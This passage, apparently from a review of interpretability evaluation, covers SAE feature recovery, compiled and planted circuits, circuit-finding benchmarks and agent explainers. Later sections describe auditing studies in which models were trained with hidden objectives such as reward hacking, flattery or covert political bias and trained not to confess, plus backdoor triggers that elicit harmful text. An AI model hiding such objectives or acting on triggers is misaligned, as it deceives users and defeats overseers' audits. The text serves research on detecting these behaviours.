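None of the 200 SAEs met the demanding standard for full recovery, which required every feature to have its own latent with a similarity of at least 0.95. Together, they matched only 215 of a possible 51,200 features, or 0.42%. They reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but with codes 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones, and they didn't learn the merged latents that the theory predicts for parent-child pairs. Plascencia calls this outcome the diffuse phase.

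A stronger penalty didn't simply fix the problem, although a weak penalty is the obvious explanation for it. Among five penalties, the median similarity was highest at λ = 0.003, and at 0.01 it was lower and the codes were denser. Doubling the training time raised the median similarity only from 0.727 to 0.729. Plascencia also trained 3,300 more SAEs with a more common training procedure, and none recovered all the features, though a third of them had only 128 latents and could not have done so.

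These SAEs clearly differ from the ideal sparse dictionary, but Plascencia doesn't establish why. Training may have missed the optimum, or the optimum may itself be diffuse for an SAE with a simple encoder. All the runs used the same random set of feature directions and one type of SAE, so the result is only weak evidence about newer designs.

### Whether reproducible features are the true ones

Researchers cannot measure recovery on a real model, but they can check whether two SAEs trained on its activations learn the same features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched the same latent in the reference, with similarities above 0.7. For BatchTopK SAEs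 on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features were shared after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million.

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller sizes, so two SAEs can reconstruct almost equally well and still contain mostly different features. In one moderately similar pair from another type of SAE, the latent in the small-sample SAE responded to medical topics and its counterpart in the reference to mathematical expressions and code. Even the 29% may be too high, because in two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the matching latents have the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs started from the same random weights.

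More data will not necessarily make the dictionaries agree. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the dictionaries will converge if training approaches the optimum and all the optimal solutions contain the same features. If several different dictionaries are equally good, two runs can produce different ones however much data is used. Ghosh and colleagues also cite a less worrying explanation from Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the features that vary between runs contribute little to reconstruction and lie in groups of directions that recur. This fits the earlier suggestion that SAEs divide up the same object in different ways.

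Agreement between runs is useful evidence that a method has recovered the true features, at least on artificial data. Across the datasets and methods that Choi and colleagues tested, dictionaries that were more similar between runs also tended to be more similar to the planted features, with a correlation of 0.90. On activations from four real models, the team's own method averaged 0.84 for agreement between runs, about 18% higher than the average for six kinds of SAE.

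A method can give consistent results that are wrong. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, gives practically the same directions each time it runs on the same data, but it cannot recover more features than the data has dimensions. Strengthening a method's built-in assumptions can make its runs agree whether or not those assumptions are true.

Runs can also agree with each other at one dictionary size but disagree with runs at another. With a small dictionary, Choi and colleagues' method learned one latent for golden retrievers in an image model. With four times as many latents, it instead learned six related ones for details such as fur, tails and muzzle shapes. TopK kept almost the same golden retriever latent at both sizes. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg would expect a broad feature that disappears to return in an even larger dictionary, alongside the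 detailed ones. They saw some cases of this in their own SAEs, but Choi and colleagues did not train dictionaries large enough to test whether it happens with their method.

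## Tests on networks with planted circuits and behaviours

Artificial activations can test whether a method finds features, but they involve no computation, so they cannot test an explanation of how a network turns its input into its output. To test such explanations, some researchers build networks that carry out steps chosen in advance. Others train a hidden behaviour into a language model and see whether investigators can find it.

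### Compiling a program into a network

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An operation that acts on each token separately becomes a layer of neurons, and an operation that moves information between tokens becomes an attention head.

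Their main example, `frac_prevs`, outputs at each position the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". It has two steps. The variable `is_x` is 1 if the current token is "x" and 0 otherwise, and `frac_prevs` is the average of `is_x` over all the tokens so far:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiler turns the program into a graph and lists the values each variable can take. It builds each operation from a library of handmade parts, assigns the parts to layers, gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, and writes out the weights. Of the 14 residual stream dimensions for `frac_prevs`, 12 hold the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds the answer. A single layer of neurons computes `is_x`, and one attention head averages it by attending equally to every token so far.

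Researchers already know the mechanism of a network with a planted circuit, but its weights are very different from those of a trained network. Most are zero, and no features are in superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make these networks more natural by training a matrix that compresses all the variables into fewer dimensions, while keeping the other weights fixed. Six dimensions were enough for the `frac_prevs` network.

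After compression, a network compiled from a program that sorts numbers still sorted almost perfectly, but the average similarity between its layers' outputs and the original's was only about 0.8. The original has a separate dimension for each place a number could move to, whereas the compressed network seems to store the place as a single number. The mechanism changed even though training had rewarded the network for matching the original at every layer. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled networks as a minimum requirement.

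### Training a network to keep the circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train a new network to carry out the compiled program. They decide in advance which part of the new network should hold which variable. During training, they make the same interchange intervention on both networks and reward the new one for giving the same output. In the example above, if they replace `is_x` at the last position with its value for "a", both networks should change their final answer from 1/2 to 1/4.

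This procedure never intervenes on the parts of the network that have no assigned variable, so those parts can perform some of the computation without affecting the score. To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues also swap values in the unassigned parts and penalise the network if its output changes. They trained each of their 16 main networks until it passed both kinds of test on every validation example. In the case they plot, the resulting weights are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network. The full collection has 86 networks, almost all based on compiled programs.

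The planted circuits are still approximate. When the researchers replaced parts with their average values, only parts in the circuit mattered, but when they set parts to zero, some outside it mattered too. This is possibly because the training allows a part outside the circuit to contribute a constant, which zeroing removes. The researchers acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely accurate, though many researchers already consider zeroing unreliable.

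The label on each network records which component computes `is_x`, but not how the neurons inside that component compute it. A dispute over the steps inside a layer, like the one about the clock and pizza algorithms, could therefore remain open even in a network with a planted circuit.

### What circuit-finding methods recover

ACDC removes connections one at a time, which is slow because it has to run the network for each one. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes two faster alternatives. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in a signal between two prompts by the output's sensitivity to that signal. EAP-IG averages the sensitivity over several points between the two prompts. Another approach, subnetwork probing, trains a mask that switches off parts or connections while preserving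 the behaviour.

On their 16 main networks, Gupta and colleagues found that ACDC identified the planted connections significantly better than subnetwork probing or plain EAP, and about as well as EAP-IG. An earlier comparison, which used circuits people had found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. But the planting may have influenced the ranking. The output of these networks was unusually insensitive to small changes, possibly because of the demanding training, which would put methods that measure sensitivity at a disadvantage.

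In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can learn what circuits look like. They trained a graph neural network, which processes nodes and the links between them, on 25 networks with known circuits, then used it to score the connections in 16 others. Its median AUROC was 0.946, slightly below that of EAP-IG. AUROC is roughly the chance that a connection from the true circuit scores higher than one from outside it.

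That sounds nearly perfect, but true circuits are small. Suppose a network has 262 connections, of which 15 belong to the circuit. If just 5% of the others get high scores, that adds 12 false connections to the 15 true ones. Tan and colleagues therefore also limited each method to as many connections as the true circuit has. The last column of the table comes from a separate test, which measures how much of the network's behaviour the chosen connections preserve, averaged over circuits of many sizes:

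| Method | Chosen connections that are true | True connections found | Behaviour preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 71% | 56% | 0.956 |
| EAP | 60% | 59% | 0.831 |
| EAP-IG | 58% | 58% | 0.945 |
| Learned method | 53% | 46% | 0.820 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 50% | 47% | 0.952 |
| Subnetwork probing, parts | 50% | 36% | 0.861 |

Even the best methods miss about four in ten of the true connections. How well a method preserves behaviour is a poor guide to how much of the planted circuit it finds. Subnetwork probing on connections preserves behaviour almost as well as ACDC but finds fewer than half of the true connections. EAP finds the most true connections but preserves behaviour much less well.

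The learned method is effectively a prior estimated from known circuits. In one control, Tan and colleagues stopped it from passing information between related connections, and the share of true connections it found fell from 46% to 30%. Both versions received the same measurements from each network, so this comes close to changing a preference while keeping the evidence fixed. However, the preference was about which connections belong together, not which of two equally supported mechanisms to believe.

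Many of the known circuits are duplicates. Tan and colleagues considered 84 InterpBench networks but dropped 48 because their circuits duplicated those of eight others. They also tried to add networks for 30 new programs, but 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their programs' behaviour.

### Equal size, different circuits

In most of these comparisons, circuit size varied along with accuracy. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, held size constant. They took the planted circuits of ten InterpBench networks, swapped some of the connections for others, and checked whether a higher faithfulness score went with better predictions of the network's answers on new prompts.

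When researchers calculated faithfulness by replacing the values of excluded connections with values from other prompts, altered circuits that predicted the network's answers less accurately than the planted circuit seldom scored higher, and those that did were only slightly less accurate. When the excluded connections were set to zero instead, a less accurate altered circuit outscored the planted one in 72% of comparisons in one network, and these altered circuits predicted the network's answers 61 percentage points less often.

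Geng and colleagues attribute such errors to the unnatural signals a circuit receives when researchers replace everything around it. They selected 100 wrong rankings, most of them between circuits that automated methods had found, and corrected 96 by restoring some of the original signals.

Geng and colleagues' results also include a near-tie. For one network, thirty runs of EAP-IG produced thirty different circuits, all the same size as the planted one. On average, they matched the network's answer 100% of the time, to two decimal places, compared with 97.8% for the planted circuit. A researcher choosing by size or predictive accuracy would not be led to the planted circuit here. Some of the thirty may differ only in connections that do nothing, since Geng and colleagues judged circuits by their behaviour, not by their overlap with the planted one.

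A model's errors might help separate equally supported mechanisms. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang (2026) studied circuits for the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. The circuits agreed with the model on at least 97% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11–42% of those it got wrong. Two circuits that match the model equally well on its correct answers could therefore differ on its mistakes. This test is of little use on InterpBench because its networks make very few mistakes.

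### Asking agents what each part does

Finding a circuit doesn't by itself show what its parts do. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) turned the InterpBench networks into a test of this second step, called AgenticInterpBench. It has 84 circuits with 163 labelled components in total. A language-model agent receives a circuit and some example inputs and outputs, and must assign each component one of five roles, describe what the component does, and say what task the whole circuit performs.

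In `frac_prevs`, the neuron layer is an "indicator", which detects a property of one token, and the attention head is an "aggregator", which summarises several tokens. One agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, noticed that the layer's output was nearly the same for every letter except "x", for which it was very different. The agent guessed that the layer detects "x" and tested this by swapping the layer's outputs for "x" and "c". The network's answers changed almost exactly as predicted.

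Khan and colleagues excluded the two name-completion circuits because an agent might recall the published explanation instead of working it out. The precaution is sensible but incomplete, since `frac_prevs` is the main example in the 2023 paper on Tracr, which may well be in a language model's training data.

Agents based on four language models assigned the right role to 67–79% of components. This is only 3–15 percentage points better than calling every attention head an "aggregator" and every neuron layer a "mapper", the most common role for each, which would be right 64% of the time. The agents' descriptions scored between 0.25 and 0.59 out of 1. The agents identified the whole task in 25–83% of cases.

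An agent can identify a circuit's task without understanding its mechanism. Khan and colleagues also ran Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 of the circuits without imposing their procedure. It identified the task as often as their own agent did, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four others, it never loaded the network and worked from the examples instead. An agent's descriptions of the components are therefore a better test of whether it has found the mechanism than its identification of the task.

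The agents also choose between equally supported hypotheses without anyone recording the choice. Each agent proposes a hypothesis, tests it, and moves on to the next component as soon as a test supports it, so if a rival would have passed the same test, the agent reports whichever it proposed first. That probably favours familiar explanations, but Khan and colleagues did not vary the order or ask for rivals. Some tests also covered only part of a hypothesis. In a circuit that detects spam keywords, one agent's hypothesis included a layer combining information from earlier words, but the experiment it planned did not test this.

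The agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the best descriptions of the planted circuits but did poorly on a circuit from an ordinary language model. Khan and colleagues gave the agents ten components of Llama 3 8B that an earlier study had linked to adding three numbers. Human judges rated only one of the Gemini agent's ten descriptions as correct, compared with eight of the Claude agent's. The Gemini agent often assumed that a component caused the answer because the component's activity was correlated with the answer.

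### Searching for a planted behaviour

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The objective was reward hacking, which means getting high scores from a training process without doing what its designers wanted. Three of the four teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

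Human teams cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a tougher method. These combinations gave 56 models.

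The investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right:

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts for which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many prompts with the start of the model's reply already written | 51.6% |
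| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools require no access to the model's internals. Tools that read or change activations, including SAEs, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had milder training against confessing. They made little difference on models taught by conversation with the same milder training, and slightly reduced success on those with the tougher training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that a tool that describes activations in words has not clearly helped auditing agents.

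SAEs helped in some cases. One set of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when users discussed specific laws. On one of these models, the investigator found the behaviour in one of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model, and in eight when it also had an SAE, which drew its attention to features about governance. However, it succeeded in 15 runs when it could write the start of the model's reply.

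*AuditBench* tests whether investigators can identify a behaviour, not whether they can explain its mechanism. Testing explanations would be difficult because the researchers planted behaviours without choosing how the network should produce them. The four models that share a behaviour might even produce it in different ways. Investigators also get ten guesses, so they seldom have to choose between rival accounts.

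Even so, some of the failures seem to reflect investigators' prior expectations. One model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations said so directly, but investigators interpreted the behaviour as sycophancy, a much better-known fault. Other investigators looked for self-preservation after reading summaries of test conversations. Investigators without the summaries almost never raised it. Sheshadri and colleagues did not compare investigators who had the same evidence but different expectations, so these cases only suggest that familiarity misled the investigators.

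Two newer methods have similar limits. Both address what a model does, but neither study examines which internal steps produce that behaviour. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, train a small add-on that makes a model describe its own hidden behaviour. The method detected all seven planted behaviours, whereas an earlier method missed some and consistently reported wrong ones in their place. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) exposes hidden behaviours by briefly retraining a few of a model's parameters, even when auditors do not know what triggers the behaviour.

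### Searching for a planted trigger

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Since the experimenters know the trigger, they can check an investigator's answer exactly. But other inputs may also produce the behaviour. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes a search for inputs that make backdoored models produce harmful text. Most of the triggers it found were gibberish with little or no relation in meaning to the planted ones. Yet their average success rate was less than 5% below that of the planted triggers, and for several models they worked better.

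An auditor who judged these triggers only by how well they worked could not identify the original. Preferring meaningful phrases would have helped, but only because people had written the triggers. That preference could mislead an auditor about a trigger that arose by accident in training.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) comes closer to varying simplicity by comparing a simple trigger with a more complex one that depends on context. Methods that look for unusual activations detected the simple trigger with an AUROC above 0.94 once a model had learned it well, but they had more difficulty with the complex one. So complexity can affect whether a method detects a backdoor, but the study did not compare two explanations of the same backdoor to determine which was right.

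*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tries to read a trigger from a model's weights. In one example the trigger is "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. The researchers had also trained the models on a decoy phrase that shares some of the trigger's wording but leads to honest behaviour, so a method cannot pass just by detecting that some phrase was special. This control is valuable, but it does not create two equally supported explanations, since anyone who typed both phrases into the model would see the difference.

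### How to test a preference with a decoy

Planted circuits fit all four preferences. Language models generated most of the programs behind the InterpBench circuits, but the programs are short and in a language designed for people to read, so the circuits are simple and their steps have recognisable names. The circuits are also sparse, with a median of 5.7% of the connections in the networks Tan and colleagues used for testing, and many have the same wiring. A method could do well on them because its results reflect the evidence or because its bias happens to match the way the experimenters built the networks.

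To separate these explanations, researchers could plant a mechanism that someone following a given preference would reject, next to a decoy they would choose. They could start from the program `frac_prevs` and build a network with two routes to the answer. The short route would average `is_x`. The long route would count the "x" tokens, count all the tokens, and divide the first count by the second. Normally the output would depend only on the long route, but if someone set that route to zero, the short one would take over, much as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small.

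A researcher could propose that the network averages and keeps counting in reserve, or that it counts and keeps averaging in reserve. For the input "x a c x", the two accounts make these predictions:

| Test | Averages, counting in reserve | Counts, averaging in reserve |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Set the averaging route to zero | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Set the counting route to zero | 1/2 | 1/2 |
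| Copy in the number of "x" tokens from "x x x a" | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The experimenters would share results only for the tests in the top three rows, which leave the accounts tied. Someone who prefers the smallest working circuit would choose averaging and be wrong. The experimenters could vary only the preference, for example by changing a method's penalty on size or asking people to favour different kinds of explanation. The interchange intervention in the bottom row would identify the correct account. The experimenters could also record how often people notice the tie and decline to choose.

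Similar designs would work for the other preferences. To test the preference for sparsity, the network could spread the count over many attention heads while the decoy uses one. For familiarity, the network could store the count as its remainders when divided by 3 and by 4, which together identify any number from 0 to 11, and the decoy could be an ordinary count. For known circuits, the decoy could be an induction head.

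The experimenters should make the simpler account true in half of the networks and the more complicated account true in the other half. Otherwise, a method that always chose the more complicated account would get a perfect score. When the evidence is exactly tied, a method that always chooses the simpler account will be right as often as the experimenters made that account true, which in this design is half of the time. The experiment can therefore measure how strongly a method or a team favours simplicity, and whether the team knows it does, but not how often the simpler account is true of networks that nobody designed.

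For that, the mechanism has to come from training. Researchers could train many ordinary networks on a task that either route would solve, then use the intervention that distinguishes the two routes to find out which one each network learned. The compressed sorting network is a single case of this kind. Training could have preserved its original encoding or produced another, and it produced a more compact one, though Lindner and colleagues had encouraged this by giving the network fewer dimensions.
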